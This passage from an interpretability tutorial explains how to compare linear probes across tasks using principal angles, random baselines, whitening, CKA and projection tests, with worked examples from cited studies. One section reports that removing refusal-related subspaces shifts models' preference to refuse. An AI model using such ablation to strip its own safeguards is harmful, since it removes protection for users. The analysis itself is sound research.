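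Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any confound, such as the length of the text, so the overlap between two probes that both detect length would easily exceed the shuffled baseline. To catch this, we can compare each probe with probes for unrelated tasks that use similar texts, the same answer format and the same number of classes. If a probe for correct arithmetic overlaps as much with a probe for whether a question mentions a person as it does with a probe for correct trivia, the overlap is weak evidence of a shared representation of correctness. The weakness of this test is that someone has to decide which tasks are unrelated.

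A third option is to draw random subspaces that favour the directions in which the activations vary most. We draw random vectors from a distribution with the same covariance matrix as the activations and compute a perpendicular basis for their span. Neuroscientists have used this method to check whether *low* overlap is surprising. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* compares the subspaces that neurons use before and during a movement. The two were nearly perpendicular, and the paper used 10,000 random subspaces with matched covariance to check whether the dimensionality of the data alone would explain this. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* applies the same kind of test with 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces.

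Matching the variance in the baseline can remove most of an apparent overlap. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, subtracted the shared part of several models' output geometries and compared the main directions of the deviations that remained. Only about 9% of the raw overlap between model families was left when measured against a baseline that matched the size of the deviations.

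However, a variance-matched baseline can be too strict when the label depends on low-variance directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) describes probes that identify which of ten languages a word comes from. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, these probes were at chance when restricted to the main directions, which held 98% of the variance, but at least 99% accurate when restricted to the remaining directions. Random subspaces that favour high-variance directions would be a poor comparison for these probes. We could instead choose random subspaces that capture about as much variance as the real rowspaces.

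### Angles depend on the coordinates

Even with a good baseline, the angle between two rowspaces depends on the coordinates, as the earlier toy example showed, and a change of units is enough to alter it. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their cosine is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Now multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 10 and refit the probes so that they give the same scores as before. The weights become (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the cosine rises to 0.995. If we divide the second coordinate by 10 instead, the weights become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and the cosine falls to 0.10. No prediction changes in either case. (With an L2 penalty, the refitted scores would match only if we rescaled the penalty too.)

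If we replace h with Mh for an invertible matrix M, the weights WM⁻¹ give the same outputs as before. All the angles are guaranteed to stay the same only if M is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform rescaling.

A network's own coordinates aren't special, because later layers can undo any such change. Lee and Kondor also prove a converse for the last layer. Let γ(x) be the final activation for input x in one network and Λ the matrix that turns it into output scores, and let γ\* and Λ\* be the same for another network. Suppose that the final activations in the first network span all d dimensions, that both matrices have rank d, and that the outputs always agree:

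Λ\*γ\*(x) = Λγ(x) for every x.

Because Λ\* has rank d, we can solve this equation for γ\*(x), which gives a fixed matrix times γ(x). Lee and Kondor show that this matrix is unique and invertible. If the outputs include constants, the two sets of activations may also differ by a shift. Identical behaviour therefore determines the final activations up to a change of coordinates, but not the angles between probes. The theorem doesn't apply directly to middle layers, where Lee and Kondor note that the possible changes may not be linear.

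### What survives a change of coordinates

A change of coordinates preserves the probes' scores, the dimension of each rowspace, and the number of dimensions the two rowspaces share. A principal angle of zero therefore stays zero in any coordinates, but an angle of 90 degrees can change. In practice, though, noise in the training data means that the angles are almost never exactly zero.

Some other properties of probes also depend on the coordinates. In one experiment, Lee and Kondor fitted probes that used squares and products of the coordinates, then applied 20 random changes of coordinates. After the matching conversion, the full probes reproduced their original scores almost exactly. A sparse probe that could use only the 50 terms selected in the original coordinates failed completely, with an average R² of −18.3. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean.)

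For a set of linear probes stacked into a matrix W, Lee and Kondor propose comparing what they call the probe-visible quotient. It treats two activations as the same if every probe gives them the same score, that is, if their difference lies in the nullspace of W. If two networks support the same set of probe scores, their quotients correspond exactly, even if their activations have different lengths. The rowspace gives one set of coordinates for the quotient, but the angles within those coordinates are not part of the quotient.

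They tested this on synthetic data in which two spaces, of 64 and 128 dimensions, contained the same eight-dimensional signal and up to 56 dimensions of irrelevant variation. They trained five probes on the first space and used unlabelled pairs of activations to learn a map between the quotients. Concepts within the span of the five probes transferred with 99% accuracy, while accuracy for a concept outside the span stayed near chance. When they kept the highest-variance directions instead of the probes' span, accuracy for the concepts in the span was only 57%, because most of those directions were irrelevant.

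Transfer between language models varied more. Lee and Kondor moved probes from Qwen 2.5 7B to Mistral 7B without using any labels from Mistral. The sentiment probe scored 0.97 (0.5 is again chance) and the toxicity probe 0.93, but the probe for attempts to bypass safety training scored only 0.67. This tests the same concept in different models rather than different tasks in one model, but it shows that probe scores can be comparable even when the raw angles are meaningless.

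### Taking the data into account

One way to remove the dependence on coordinates is to whiten the activations, which means changing coordinates so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, the cosine between two single-row probes after whitening is

wᵀCv / √(wᵀCw · vᵀCv).

For two probes with one row each, the whitened cosine is the correlation between their scores, so a change of coordinates doesn't affect it. If the two coordinates in the earlier example are uncorrelated and start with equal variance, the whitened cosine is 0.71 before and after the rescaling. For probes with several rows, the cosines of the principal angles after whitening are the canonical correlations between the two sets of scores. The first is the highest correlation between a weighted sum of one set and a weighted sum of the other. Each later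 one is the highest correlation between sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier sums.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses the whitened cosine to compare probes that separate true from false statements in different domains. Ying and colleagues trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested each one on the other domains. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the whitened cosine explained 98%. Most of the ordinary cosines were near zero, even between the probes for definitions and empirical facts, although the definitions probe scored 0.99 out of 1 on empirical facts. Ying and colleagues attribute the low cosines to the thousands of directions in which the activations hardly vary, which add noise to the ordinary cosine but can't affect predictions.

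The close fit also has a simple mathematical explanation. For task B's probe, the least-squares formula from earlier gives v = cC⁻¹Δ, so wᵀCv = c(w·Δ), where Δ is the difference between B's class averages. Divided by the spread of A's scores, this measures how well task A's probe separates B's two classes, so the whitened cosine is almost a measure of transfer itself. The whitened cosine also depends on the data used to calculate C. Ying and colleagues used the test data, so the similarity between the same two probes can differ from one data set to another.

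If we weight the overlap by the data, we have to weight the baseline too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does this for a related score that compares weight matrices, on the grounds that unrelated matrices can overlap more when the data occupies few dimensions. It multiplies 1,000 pairs of random matrices by the main directions of the data, scaled by how much the data varies along each direction, and calculates the score for each pair.

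The causal inner product, proposed by Park, Choe and Veitch in 2024, takes its scale from the model's vocabulary instead. The model's last step scores each word by the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that word. The causal inner product of two probe directions w and v is wᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the average of γγᵀ over these word vectors γ. Under certain assumptions, two concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and its gender, are perpendicular by this measure. The result doesn't change if we convert the activations, the word vectors and the probes to new coordinates together. But it is a natural choice only for the last layer, where the model takes dot products of the activations with the word vectors directly.

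Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product helps to carry concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, it did better than a plain rotation between the languages in 50.3% of the 68 cases. A control matrix with the same eigenvalues as Σ but random directions did better than the rotation in 51.0%. The specific directions of Σ therefore gave no measurable benefit in this application, though this is not evidence against using the causal inner product to compare probes.

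Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the projected activations directly. Let the rows of H be the activations for a set of examples. We compute X = HQ_A and Y = HQ_B, subtract the mean of each column, and calculate

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is high when examples that are close together in one projection are also close together in the other. For single-row probes, it equals the squared correlation between their scores. In the earlier toy example with two perpendicular probes whose scores were always proportional, the overlap is 0 but CKA is 1. With several rows, CKA gives more weight to directions with high variance, and it can change with the coordinates because the perpendicular bases do.

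### Tracking nine language tasks during training

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used principal angles to compare probes trained on 290 snapshots of BERT models, covering five random starting points and two million training steps. They trained 2,610 probes, one for each snapshot and task. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the probes' performance improved fastest, each task's subspace moved by about 45 degrees from one snapshot to the next. By the end of training, it still moved by 5 to 20 degrees, although performance on some tasks had levelled off long before.

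The angles between tasks broadly matched linguistic intuition. The subspaces for parts of speech and grammatical relations were close, while the one for a text's topic was more distinct. Related tasks overlapped most between training steps 10,000 and 100,000 and then moved apart. A weaker form of the same pattern of similarity between tasks was present before training, so some of the overlap must come from properties of the words and labels that are detectable even in a random network.

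The number of classes also affects these comparisons. After centring, a probe for 51 parts of speech can have a rowspace of 50 dimensions. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would be about 75 degrees from such a rowspace, but about 87 degrees from the rowspace of a three-class probe. Raw angles can therefore make tasks with many classes look more closely related than they are.

For the same task, probes from models with different random starting points were more than 80 degrees apart, even though they performed similarly. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the starting point strongly affects the learned representation. But the angles could be just as large if the models represented the same information in different coordinates.

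### Correct answers and chosen answers

Park and colleagues avoid this problem because their probes for the correct option and the chosen option use the same activations from the same model. On the three benchmarks where the correct-option probe disagreed most with the model's answers, the mean angle between the rowspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In later layers, the angle rose close to the random baseline of 88.7 degrees, but the projected activations stayed similar by CKA. Park and colleagues explain that projections onto nearly perpendicular subspaces can still be correlated when the activations vary mainly in a few directions.

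They also compared eight benchmarks to see whether larger angles went with more frequent disagreement between the first probe and the model's answer. The rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though the second wasn't statistically significant. The design produces part of this relationship, because the two probes' labels differ only when the model answers incorrectly. Qwen answered 91% of questions correctly on one benchmark, so the probes had the same labels for 91% of the examples, and we'd expect them to learn similar directions. When a model is wrong more often, the labels differ more and the directions should too. A useful control would be to replace the model's wrong answers with random wrong options and see how much the angle changes.

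### Different kinds of refusal

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* compares subspaces for five kinds of request that a model might refuse, such as requests for pirated material or help with scams. Instead of using probes, the researchers subtracted each request's activation under an instruction to refuse from its activation under an instruction to comply, or the reverse. For each kind of request, they kept the two main directions in which these differences varied.

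The raw overlaps were high, largely because all five subspaces included directions related to the decision to refuse or comply. After removing two such directions, the average overlap was 0.67 in Llama 3 8B, 0.33 in Mistral 7B and 0.27 in Gemma 2 9B. Random planes had overlaps of 0.0005 to 0.0006, as the formula predicts. Random alignment therefore can't explain the results, but the same two instructions appeared in every category, and their wording may have contributed to the overlap. Subspaces for unrelated requests under the same instructions would be a more informative baseline than random planes.

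*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* also reports the effects of removing one category's subspace from the activations of the running model. In Llama, this changed the model's preference for refusing, measured as a difference in log-probability, by an average of 4.06 for requests in that category and 3.71 for requests in the others. Removing random planes changed it by about 0.01. But the overlap between two categories was a poor predictor of how strongly one affected the other, with correlations of 0.43 in Llama, 0.21 in Mistral and 0.16 in Gemma. One possible reason is that the researchers excluded the two decision directions when they calculated the overlaps, but left them in the subspaces they removed. The effects were also often asymmetric, so removing category A's subspace could change behaviour on category B much more than the reverse. An overlap score can't predict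 this difference because it has a single value for each pair of categories.

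## Measuring how much one task's rowspace tells about another task

Rowspace information, unlike an overlap score, uses the tasks' labels. Four measurements together show how much information task A's rowspace contains about task B.

### Four measurements

We need probe A, trained only on task A, and labelled activations for task B from the same layer and position, split into a training set and a test set. The procedure is as follows:

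1. Apply probe A to task B's test activations without changing it. This shows whether the rule that probe A learned also works on task B.
2. Project task B's activations onto A's rowspace, train a new probe on the projected training set, and score it on the projected test set. This shows how much a linear probe can learn about task B's labels from A's rowspace alone.
3. Project task B's activations onto A's nullspace, which removes A's rowspace, and train a new probe on what remains. This shows how much a linear probe can learn about task B's labels without A's rowspace.
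4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many random subspaces of the same dimension as A's rowspace. This shows how much accuracy we'd keep or lose with any subspace of that size.

Step 1 makes sense only if the tasks have matching labels, such as "correct" and "wrong". The other steps also work between tasks with different labels, such as a two-class task and a ten-class task. If step 1 succeeds, step 2 should too, because probe A's scores depend only on the projected activation and the new probe could copy probe A's weights. But step 2 can succeed when step 1 fails, since the new probe can combine the same directions differently.

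Task A's rowspace is sufficient for decoding task B if the new probe in step 2 does as well as a probe on the full activations. It is necessary if the new probe in step 3 does no better than chance. Both terms here describe what linear probes can decode from stored activations. Testing whether the network uses the subspace requires changing activations while the model runs.

*It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) used both projections on multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages. The nullspace projection was meant to make the activations neutral between languages, and the rowspace projection was meant to keep only the parts that identify the language.

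### A normalised score

Steps 2 and 4 can be combined into one number:

score = (kept − random) / (full − random),

where "kept" is the accuracy inside A's rowspace, "random" is the average accuracy inside random subspaces, and "full" is the accuracy on the whole activation. Suppose these are 82%, 58% and 90%. The score is then (82 − 58)/(90 − 58) = 24/32 = 0.75. A score of 0 means that A's rowspace is no better than a random subspace, and a score of 1 means that it loses no accuracy. The score can be negative, and it can slightly exceed 1 if discarding irrelevant directions reduces overfitting.

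*Logical subspace in LLMs* uses a similar score, but subtracts chance accuracy instead of the accuracy of random subspaces. If chance is 50%, the example scores (82 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.8. But a random subspace would score 0.2, so part of the 0.8 reflects only the number of dimensions. As with overlap scores, random subspaces matched for variance are a stricter baseline.

The score becomes unreliable when random subspaces do almost as well as the full activation. An argument in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows how this can happen. If the activations all lie in an m-dimensional subspace, we can write each one as a = Uz, where z has m entries. A random projection P with at least m outputs gives PUz. PU almost certainly has full column rank, so we can recover z, and with it the whole activation. Then "random" equals "full" and the score is 0/0. It is best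 to report the three accuracies along with the score.

Projecting a task's activations onto its own probe's rowspace can't change the probe's output, so the unchanged accuracy isn't evidence of anything. This holds for any linear probe, including one that has memorised random labels. Similarly, if we remove the rowspace, the original probe gives every input the same scores, so its failure is guaranteed too.

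A milder version of this problem occurs when two tasks have similar labels for the same inputs, because a probe for one can then predict the other's labels just by being good at its own task. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) checks for this using probes that predict how much Gemma 3 27B prefers various tasks while playing different characters. For every ordered pair of characters, the first character's probe correlated more strongly with the second's preferences than the two sets of preferences correlated with each other. Similar labels therefore can't fully explain the transfer, although noise in the measured preferences might account for some of the gap. The probes' weights were only weakly aligned.

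### Accuracy or bits

Log loss, unlike accuracy, takes into account how confident the probe is. We calculate it by averaging −log₂ p over the test examples, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the true label. With two equally common classes, a probe that always gives each class a probability of 50% has a log loss of 1 bit per label. A probe with a log loss of 0.36 bits therefore provides 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 bits of information about each label.

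Probes with the same accuracy can provide very different amounts of information. Suppose one probe gives its chosen class a probability of 82% every time and is right 82% of the time. Its log loss is 0.68 bits, so it provides 0.32 of the label's 1 bit. Another probe gives the correct class a probability of 100% on 64% of the examples and gives each class 50% on the rest. If it picks a class at random on those, its accuracy is also 82%, but it provides 0.64 bits.

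The choice of measure also affects the normalised score. If each probe in the first example always predicts with confidence equal to its accuracy, the full activation provides 0.53 bits, A's rowspace 0.32 and a random subspace 0.02. The score is then about 0.59, instead of the 0.75 calculated from accuracy.

Description length, which Voita and Titov proposed as a measure for probes in 2020, also reflects how much data a probe needs. In one version, we imagine sending the labels in blocks to someone who already has the activations. After each block, we train a probe on all the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. The total number of bits is low if the probe can predict the labels well after training on only a few. Probes might reach the same final accuracy on two rowspaces, but the task is easier to learn from the one with the shorter description length.

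### Sufficient but not necessary

In the example with accuracies of 90%, 82% and 58%, suppose a new probe reaches 86% after we remove A's rowspace and 90% after we remove random subspaces instead. A's rowspace is then nearly sufficient for decoding task B but far from necessary. Accuracy is 40 points above chance with the full activation, 32 points with the rowspace alone and 36 points with the remainder. The last two gains add up to more than 40 because the rowspace and the remainder contain much of the same information.

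*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example of this redundancy. Let the activation be h = (y, y), where y is the label, and suppose the probe reads only the first coordinate. That coordinate is sufficient to predict y perfectly, but it isn't necessary, because removing it leaves the activation (0, y), and a new probe can predict y perfectly from the second coordinate.

Jiang also found a lot of redundancy in trained networks. The experiments used small models that track simple quantities, such as how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested or whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones. When Jiang removed one probe direction, a new probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases. New probes also recovered when Jiang removed the old probe's whole rowspace. For nesting depth, the five types of network had activations of length 128. After INLP had removed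 100 directions, new probes were still 31% to 45% accurate on average, where chance is about 9%.

Step 3 trains a new probe because the old one can't detect this redundancy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied activations for the same mathematics problems in eleven languages. They removed a ten-dimensional subspace built from differences between the languages' average activations. In three of the four models, the accuracy of the original language probe fell from 100% to between 24% and 36%. But new probes trained after the removal were still more than 99.7% accurate in all four models.

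A drop in the old probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the removed subspace is specific to the label. Removing the language directions made the three old probes fail, while removing random ten-dimensional subspaces left them at 100%. But removing the ten directions of highest variance, chosen without using the language labels, also reduced their accuracy to between 19% and 36%.

In *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found the same pattern between tasks. They trained probes on multilingual BERT to predict the gender of people described in short biographies in English, French or Spanish. Without retraining, the Spanish probe was 97.3% accurate on English biographies, compared with 99.3% for the English probe. The direction the Spanish probe uses is therefore almost sufficient for predicting gender in English.

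They then ran 100 rounds of INLP on the Spanish data and removed the resulting subspace from the English activations. A classifier could still predict gender in English with 98.1% accuracy. Removing the subspace found with English data reduced this to 53.7%, the same as always guessing the more common gender.

The individual INLP directions explain the difference. The first English and French directions had a cosine of 0.78, the second pair 0.60 and the third 0.45, while the average absolute cosine across all pairs was only 0.04. The strongest gender directions are partly shared between the languages, and one good shared direction is enough for a probe to transfer. But to make gender undecodable in English, we'd have to remove every direction that encodes it, including those specific to English.

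### Keeping only the probe's directions

Removal can also be uninformative when we test the model's own classifier instead of a new probe. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) studied models trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In its data, the second sentence replaces a phrase in the first with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but under negation the direction reverses, and "I didn't see an animal" implies "I didn't see a dog". The right answer depends on two features: the relation between the phrases, and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of the implication.

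Rozanova and colleagues used INLP to find directions for each feature in the input vector of the model's final classifier. They then altered the vector and passed it to the classifier. In the two models that performed best, with about 80% accuracy, removing the directions for either feature, or for both combined, changed accuracy by less than two points. By the usual reasoning, this means the models use neither feature, even though the correct answer depends on exactly those two.

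Rozanova and colleagues also removed the directions for the answer. This reduced one model's accuracy by 16.5 points but the other's by only 1.6, to about 78%. Yet newly trained probes then predicted the answer with only about 41% accuracy. The paper describes the final classifier as linear. If so, its weights are a linear probe that is still 78% accurate, so INLP can't have removed all the linearly decodable information. If the classifier is actually nonlinear, it may use information that linear probes miss. In either case, the small drop doesn't show that the removed directions are irrelevant.

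They then kept only the directions that the probes had found, adding more with each round of INLP. They call this "mnestic" probing, in contrast to the earlier "amnesic" probing, which removes those directions. With the directions for the answer or for the two features combined, accuracy rose steeply after the first few rounds. It rose almost as steeply with the directions for the relation between the phrases, but the directions for the context didn't raise it much faster than random ones.

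Keeping only a few directions separated the features better than removing them, because each direction matters more when there are only a few. When we remove a handful of directions from a vector with hundreds of dimensions, many of the remaining directions may carry similar information. But accuracy must eventually rise as we keep more directions, so the useful comparison is how quickly it rises with probe directions versus random ones.

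Even three random directions sometimes matched the accuracy of the full vector, but sometimes they did much worse. A single random subspace could therefore make a relevant feature look irrelevant, so step 4 uses many of them.

Mnestic probing differs slightly from step 2 because it keeps the model's classifier fixed. If accuracy is low, the directions may still contain information that the classifier can't use without the rest of the vector but that a new probe could learn to use.

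### Why the result depends on which task comes first

The measurements needn't be symmetric. Suppose the first two coordinates of an activation are each equally likely to be positive or negative, independently. Task A's label is the sign of the first coordinate, and task B's label is the combination of both signs, which gives four classes. B's rowspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, so it predicts task A's labels perfectly. A's rowspace contains only the first coordinate, so it predicts task B's labels with 50% accuracy. The overlap score for this pair is 1, because A's rowspace lies inside B's.

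Single-row probes can also give asymmetric results if the noise differs between the tasks. In the earlier example of correlated noise, task A's probe was (1, −10) and task B's was (1, 0). If the noise in the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in both tasks and the noise in the second has a standard deviation of 0.1, probe B is 84% accurate on task A, but probe A is only 76% accurate on task B. Probe A uses the second coordinate to cancel noise, but in task B using it adds noise instead.

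Some asymmetry arises because one task is harder to decode. In the study of gender probes, the Spanish probe was 97.3% accurate on English biographies, while the English probe was 84.0% accurate on Spanish ones. Each was about two points less accurate than the target language's own probe. But always guessing the more common gender is 53.7% accurate in English and 72.6% accurate in Spanish. If we use these baselines instead of random subspaces, the normalised scores are 0.96 for Spanish to English and 0.86 for English to Spanish.

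How well a probe transfers can depend more on the data it was trained on than on what it predicts. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens a model still has to write, then tested them on other datasets. Probes trained on natural-language datasets beat a simple baseline for the new dataset in 29 of 44 tests, but probes trained on synthetic tasks such as counting beat it in only 2 of 28. For example, a probe trained on counting had an average error of 229 tokens on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, while always predicting the dataset's median gave an error of 172.

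### What refitting can change for a single-row probe

A large error like this doesn't show that the counting probe reads the wrong direction. The probe might rank answers by length quite well but have the wrong scale or constant for longer texts. Projecting activations onto a single row w leaves one number per example, s = w·h, up to a fixed scale. Any new linear probe on that number has the form as + b, so retraining can reverse the sign, change the scale or move the threshold, but it can't change the order of the examples except by reversing it.

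To ignore scale and threshold, we can use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5. For single-row probes, steps 1 and 2 therefore give the same AUROC unless the new probe reverses the sign, which changes an AUROC of x to 1 − x.

Mehrafarin and Konstas applied each of their reasoning probes to the other 24 tasks and measured AUROC. In both models, 587 of the 600 ordered pairs scored above chance. But the average AUROC was 0.66 for LLaMA and 0.63 for Qwen, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 within a task, so the probes lost more than half of their advantage over chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a wrong threshold can't explain this loss. Control probes that could use only an activation's position in the text averaged 0.52 and 0.51 when transferred, so position explains little of the transfer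 that remained.

Transfer was better between tasks with the same type of reasoning, such as two logic puzzles, averaging 0.71 for LLaMA and 0.67 for Qwen. For Qwen, two arithmetic tasks were among the three worst to train on, but neither was among the three hardest to predict.

### A probe for mistakes in nine annotation tasks

A reversed sign may explain the one failure in *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (Chandok and Park, 2026). Chandok and Park trained a model to imitate simulated people labelling scientific images, for example by tracking neurons across video frames or tracing roads in aerial photographs. The model predicts from screenshots where the person will click next. The simulated people sometimes make mistakes and then undo them, so Chandok and Park could train linear probes to predict whether the next click would be a mistake.

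A single probe trained on all nine tasks had an AUROC of 0.87. To test whether the model represents mistakes in a shared way, each task was held out in turn and a probe was trained on the other eight. The average AUROC on the held-out task was 0.71, and eight of the nine tasks were above chance. Training on eight tasks favours directions that work for several of them, so this is a better test of a shared direction than transfer from a single task, where the probe may rely on features specific to that task.

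The exception was 3D Exploration, in which the person rotates an object and then clicks a button to name its shape. Its AUROC was 0.29, so the probe tended to give correct clicks higher mistake scores than mistakes. Refitting the probe on the same line can reverse its sign and raise the AUROC to 0.71, equal to the average across all the tasks. The probe's direction therefore carries information about mistakes in this task, even though the unchanged probe does worse than chance.

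Chandok and Park point out that mistakes in 3D Exploration are wrong classifications, while mistakes in the other tasks mostly involve putting a marker in the wrong place. They conclude that the model has a partly shared representation of placement errors rather than a general concept of a mistake.

Some of the transfer may also have a simpler explanation. The probes were trained on all clicks, including clicks on navigation buttons, which are never mistakes in the simulation. A probe could therefore score above chance by detecting that the next click will place a marker, whether or not the marker is in the right place. Comparing only wrong placements with correct ones would test this.

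## High overlap without a common concept

If the probe for mistakes in the annotation tasks detected only that the next click would place a marker, it would still transfer between tasks, even though the model had no concept of a mistake. Several other situations produce high scores without a common concept. Comparisons with random subspaces and shuffled labels rarely reveal these cases, because the two probes use the same directions and those directions predict both labels. We need other tests to find out what the directions represent.

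### Correlated labels

Suppose a network represents whether a trivia question is about a famous person (f1) but not whether its own answer is correct (f2). The network is more accurate on questions about famous people, so the two labels agree on 90% of questions. Since the activations contain no information about f2 beyond what f1 provides, a probe for f2 can do no better than predict f1. It therefore has 90% accuracy and the same rowspace as the f1 probe.

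All the measurements described so far would suggest a shared representation. The overlap is 1, and the normalised score is also 1 because the f1 probe predicts f2 as well as a probe trained on the full activations. If f1 lies along a single direction, a new probe for f2 falls to chance once we remove that direction. The overlap also easily exceeds the shuffled-label baseline, as it would with any other confound.

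We can expose the problem by balancing the data so that all four label combinations are equally common. If each label is evenly split, 1,000 questions include 450 about famous people that the model answers correctly, 450 about other people that it answers wrongly, and 50 of each remaining combination. Keeping 50 of each combination leaves 200 questions. The f2 probe is right only on the 100 where the labels agree, so its accuracy falls to 50%. A new probe trained on balanced data does no better. If the network represented correctness separately, the new probe would predict it, and we could compare that probe's rowspace with that of f1.

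Correlated labels can also inflate the overlap when the network represents both concepts. Suppose it stores f1 on one axis and f2 on a perpendicular axis, each as 1 or −1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the labels agree on 90% of examples, the least-squares probes are proportional to (1.36, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.36). Each probe gives weight to the other concept's axis because this helps compensate for the noise on its own axis. The cosine between the probes is 0.87, although the two axes are perpendicular. On balanced data, the probes are proportional to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine is 0.

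### Probes that use features they don't need

In these examples, the probe gains accuracy by using the other feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use such a feature even when it doesn't improve accuracy. The proof assumes that some coordinates of the activation depend on the concept and the rest on another task, and that the concept's coordinates separate its labels perfectly. It also assumes that training finds the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches this boundary on separable data if trained for long enough.

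The proof starts with an ideal probe that uses only the concept's coordinates. If the other task's coordinates also separate the concept's labels for the few examples closest to this probe's boundary, tilting the probe slightly towards those coordinates increases the margin. The largest-margin probe therefore gives them some weight.

This effect can be large, as a two-dimensional example shows. The first coordinate represents the concept and the second represents the other task. The positive examples of the concept are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) both classify all four correctly, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41, so training selects the second. The best probe for the other task is (0, 1), so the two tasks' probes have an overlap of 0.5 even though their concepts are on perpendicular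 axes.

Balancing the labels isn't always enough, since they are already balanced here. The two coordinates agree for the examples near the boundary and disagree only for those far from it. A new example at (0.5, −1) would reveal the problem, because the concept is present but the probe's score is negative. Test data should therefore include examples where the concept is hard to classify and the two labels disagree.

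Kumar and colleagues also tested probes on a concept that was absent from the activations. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without negation words such as "never" and "nobody". They then trained probes to detect negation words in data where negation and contradiction were correlated to different degrees. With no correlation, accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. Accuracy rose with the correlation, as we would expect if the probes were detecting contradiction instead.

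Removing such a probe's rowspace can also give misleading results. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues took classifiers that didn't use a given concept and removed that concept with INLP, which should have left their accuracy unchanged. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated, the accuracy of the contradiction classifier eventually fell to chance. In two Twitter datasets, where the unwanted concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. A drop in task B's accuracy after we remove task A's rowspace may therefore mean only that probe A had picked up task B's features.

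Kumar and colleagues measure how much a probe depends on another label by testing it on examples where the usual correlation between the two labels fails. The spuriousness score is |1 − a/a\*|, where a is the probe's accuracy on these examples and a\* is the accuracy, on the same examples, of a probe trained on data where the other label never varies. In the trivia example, the f2 probe gets all of them wrong, while a probe trained only on questions about famous people could only guess, with an accuracy of 0.5, so the score is |1 − 0/0.5| = 1. A score of 0 means the two probes are equally accurate on these examples.

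Both balancing and the spuriousness score require labels for the property that we suspect of causing the overlap. If the overlap comes from a property nobody has thought of, neither method will detect it.

### Shared ingredients

Two quantities may also have similar probes because they depend on some of the same things. Suppose task A is to predict a + b and task B is to predict a + c, and the network stores a, b and c on three perpendicular axes but computes neither sum. The probes are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the cosine between them is 0.5. The network represents a, which both tasks need, but it has no representation of a sum that it could use in both.

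*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* found that this kind of overlap may be very common in arithmetic. It examined 108 quantities involved in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as digits, carries and intermediate products, in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. The researchers averaged the activations at the "=" sign for each value of each quantity. For each quantity, they then found the main directions in which these averages differed and kept only those that stood out from the results of 1,000 random shuffles of the values.

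Two quantities counted as aligned if the smallest angle between their subspaces was more than 10 degrees below the fifth percentile for random subspaces of the same dimensions. On average, 80% of pairs met this criterion for addition and 90% for multiplication. These percentages don't measure how much the subspaces overlap, and part of the alignment may come from high-variance directions.

The paper attributes the alignment partly to related quantities depending on the same digits. For example, the last digit of 23 × 17 = 391 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, the product of the units digits. An answer ends in 1 when that product is 1, 21 or 81, so the average activation for answers ending in 1 is a weighted average of the average activations for those three products. The same is true of the other final digits. If we keep all the directions in which the averages differ, the subspace for the last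 digit must lie inside the subspace for the product of the units digits. The overlap score is then 1 for any network, even one with random weights.

The labels can't be balanced here, because no multiplication problem has a units product of 21 and an answer ending in 4. Instead, for 46 of the 108 quantities, the researchers listed related quantities in advance and removed their subspaces from the activations. They then looked at the shape that the remaining activations formed, such as a helix whose radius changes with the value. If the evidence for this shape over a generic smooth curve increased after the removal, they called the shape "owned" by the quantity. Otherwise, they called it "inherited".

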